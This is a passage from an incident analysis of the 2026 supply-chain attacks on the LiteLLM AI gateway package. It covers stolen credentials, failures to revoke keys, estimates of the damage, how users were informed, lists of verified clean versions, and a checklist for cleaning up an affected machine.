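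Stolen credentials also keep working after the malware is removed. According to Martin, within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. LiteLLM had removed the last malicious image nearly two hours earlier. Wiz compared this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. After the March attack, the first tests of stolen credentials came within as little as 24 hours, according to Wiz's account in Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*.

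The October malware encrypted the data before sending it, so a company can't tell from its network traffic which credentials it lost. The only safe assumption is that the attacker has everything the machine could read.

### Two failures to revoke credentials

Both attacks on LiteLLM followed an earlier leak that someone had noticed and failed to close. In March the leak was at Aqua, Trivy's developer, and in October it was LiteLLM's own master key.

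| | Aqua (Trivy) | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| What the team did | Replaced its credentials, but not all at once | Identified the exposed keys but never revoked one of them |
| Why the attacker kept access | A surviving credential still worked, and could have given access to the replacements | The master key still worked |
| Time until the malicious release | 18 days after Aqua disclosed the intrusion | 147 days after the exposure |
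| What would have helped | Revoking all the old credentials before creating new ones | Testing that each old key no longer worked |

Aqua had the harder task. Revoking all credentials at once is safer than replacing them one at a time. It may stop a team's own builds and services for hours, but a second attack would do much more harm.

LiteLLM made a bookkeeping mistake. A list that assigned each exposed key to a named person would have helped, as long as that person could cross off a key only after trying it and confirming that the service rejected it. This test takes seconds and would also have caught the old PyPI token that Ultralytics left active in 2024.

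LiteLLM was right to revoke every token after the October attack. The attacker had had owner access for 11 days and might have taken more tokens than LiteLLM knew about.

### The August estimate of the March damage

Five months after the March attack, Ofonagoro (2026) reported a much larger estimate of the damage in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. The malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of CI/CD pipelines. Four days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* described the data as leaked online.

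A credential is exposed if the malware could have read it, and leaked if somebody else now has it. An organisation can have exposed credentials but no leaked ones, for example because its firewall stopped the malware from sending anything. A leaked credential does no further harm once its owner has revoked it.

The estimated number of pipelines is higher than PyPI's count of downloads, so the pipelines can't all have downloaded a malicious version from PyPI. The estimate may include installations from caches and mirrors, or pipelines whose secrets were stored on an affected machine. It may also include victims of the wider campaign, which Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces from Trivy to npm and another security scanner.

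The number of organisations depends on how the researchers identified them. If they worked from the stolen data, as TechRadar's headline suggests, they probably relied on clues such as e-mail addresses and repository names. One contractor's laptop can hold credentials for several clients, and all of them would count as exposed even if none had installed LiteLLM. The count would also miss victims whose data never surfaced. The figure of 2,500 is best read as a rough estimate of how many organisations had reason to replace credentials, not how many were broken into. Australian police have since charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, and a trial might produce better evidence.

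### Telling users what happened

During the March attack, accounts that were probably automated flooded the public GitHub thread about the malware to drown out the warnings. The unsigned web page *SUPPLY CHAIN ATTACK* reports 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds, but gives no evidence for these numbers. A project can protect itself by locking the thread to its own members and linking to an incident page that outsiders can't edit. If the attacker may control the project's GitHub account, that page should be hosted outside GitHub.

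Users need exact hours so that they can search their logs. LiteLLM's October notice gave separate hours for PyPI and the container images, which was an improvement on March. It defined affected image users as those who had run one of the images during the listed hours, which misses anyone who downloaded an image then but first started it the next day.

The March instructions had worse problems. By default, the log-searching scripts that Dholakia and Jaffer published covered jobs from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the current day. PyPI didn't quarantine the package until about 13:11, so the scripts missed the last 27 minutes or so. Anyone who ran them unchanged on 25 March searched the wrong day, although a note told users to adjust the date. The post also recommended checking the installed version with `pip show litellm`, which would have started the malware if version 1.82.8 was installed. LiteLLM's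 October notice warned users about starting Python.

The first explanation of a cause is often wrong. On the evening of 21 October LiteLLM announced that the attacker had probably found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal server. Two days later it published the real cause, the unrevoked master key. LiteLLM kept the old text as a record of the investigation and added a note at the top saying that parts of it were wrong, with a link to the full account. This is better than silently rewriting the text, because people who acted on the first version can see what has changed. But it doesn't correct copies, and Cornelißen and the Korean summary had both repeated the theory about the logs before LiteLLM withdrew it, though both noted that it was unconfirmed. A project can limit the problem by telling users straight away what they must do and waiting for evidence before it names a cause.

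If the company behind LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, it had to send the authorities an early warning by about 13:00 UTC on 22 October, well before it knew the cause.

### Lists of verified versions

After an attack, users want to know which version they can safely install. In March, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases by computing each file's hash, searching the file for known signs of the malware and comparing its contents with the matching source code on GitHub. It then listed 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images as clean. An outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed the result.

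The hashes matter because a version number alone doesn't identify a file. A PyPI release can contain several files, and an attacker with a working token could once have added a malicious one to a release that was years old. PyPI knew of no case where this had happened, but it now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, as Seth Larson explains in *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*.

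A release listed as "clean" is free of the malware but may still have other vulnerabilities. The eight newest PyPI releases on LiteLLM's March list all contained CVE-2026-42208, a database flaw that attackers began to use a month later. In October LiteLLM recommended version 1.106.2, which came out before the public fix for the critical flaw in its enterprise features. A list of verified versions should therefore have an expiry date, or at least a reminder to upgrade when normal releases resume.

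### A checklist for an affected machine

These steps apply to a machine that may have run LiteLLM 1.107.0. Most of them come from LiteLLM's own instructions, which Cornelißen summarises.

1. **Disconnect the machine from the network.** The malware can then no longer send data or fetch new code. If the machine is a virtual server, save a copy of its disk for later investigation.
2. **Look for the malware without starting Python.** Search the whole disk for `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and a folder called `litellm-1.107.0.dist-info`, because each virtual environment has its own package folder. Some Linux systems have a harmless `sitecustomize.py`, so check the size of any file with that name. The malicious one has 25,509 bytes. For containers, compare the image digest.
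3. **Rebuild the machine if possible.** The background process may have installed something else, so a fresh system or image is safer than a repaired one. If that isn't possible, end the process that holds `/tmp/remote_code_loader.lock`, delete the three files and their compiled `.pyc` copies, and only then use pip to install a clean version.
4. **Revoke and replace every credential the machine could read, working from a different machine.** This includes cloud roles, SSH keys, the database password, passwords saved in a browser, and the tokens of other developer tools. On a gateway it also includes the master key, the keys issued to users, and the keys for outside AI services. New credentials created on the infected machine may be stolen as well.
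5. **Confirm that the old credentials no longer work.**
6. **Search the logs for signs of theft.** Connections to `www.litellm.dev` are one. Requests from Python programs to 169.254.169.254, the address at which a cloud server obtains its own credentials, are another. On Amazon's cloud, look for `GetCallerIdentity` calls by the server's role around the time of installation, and for any use of that role from outside.
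7. **Check the bills for AI services.** Unexpected use of expensive models may be the first visible sign of a stolen key.

Users should complete the fourth step even if the others find nothing. Restarting a container or emptying the `/tmp` folder can erase the traces, and a stolen key still works after they are gone.
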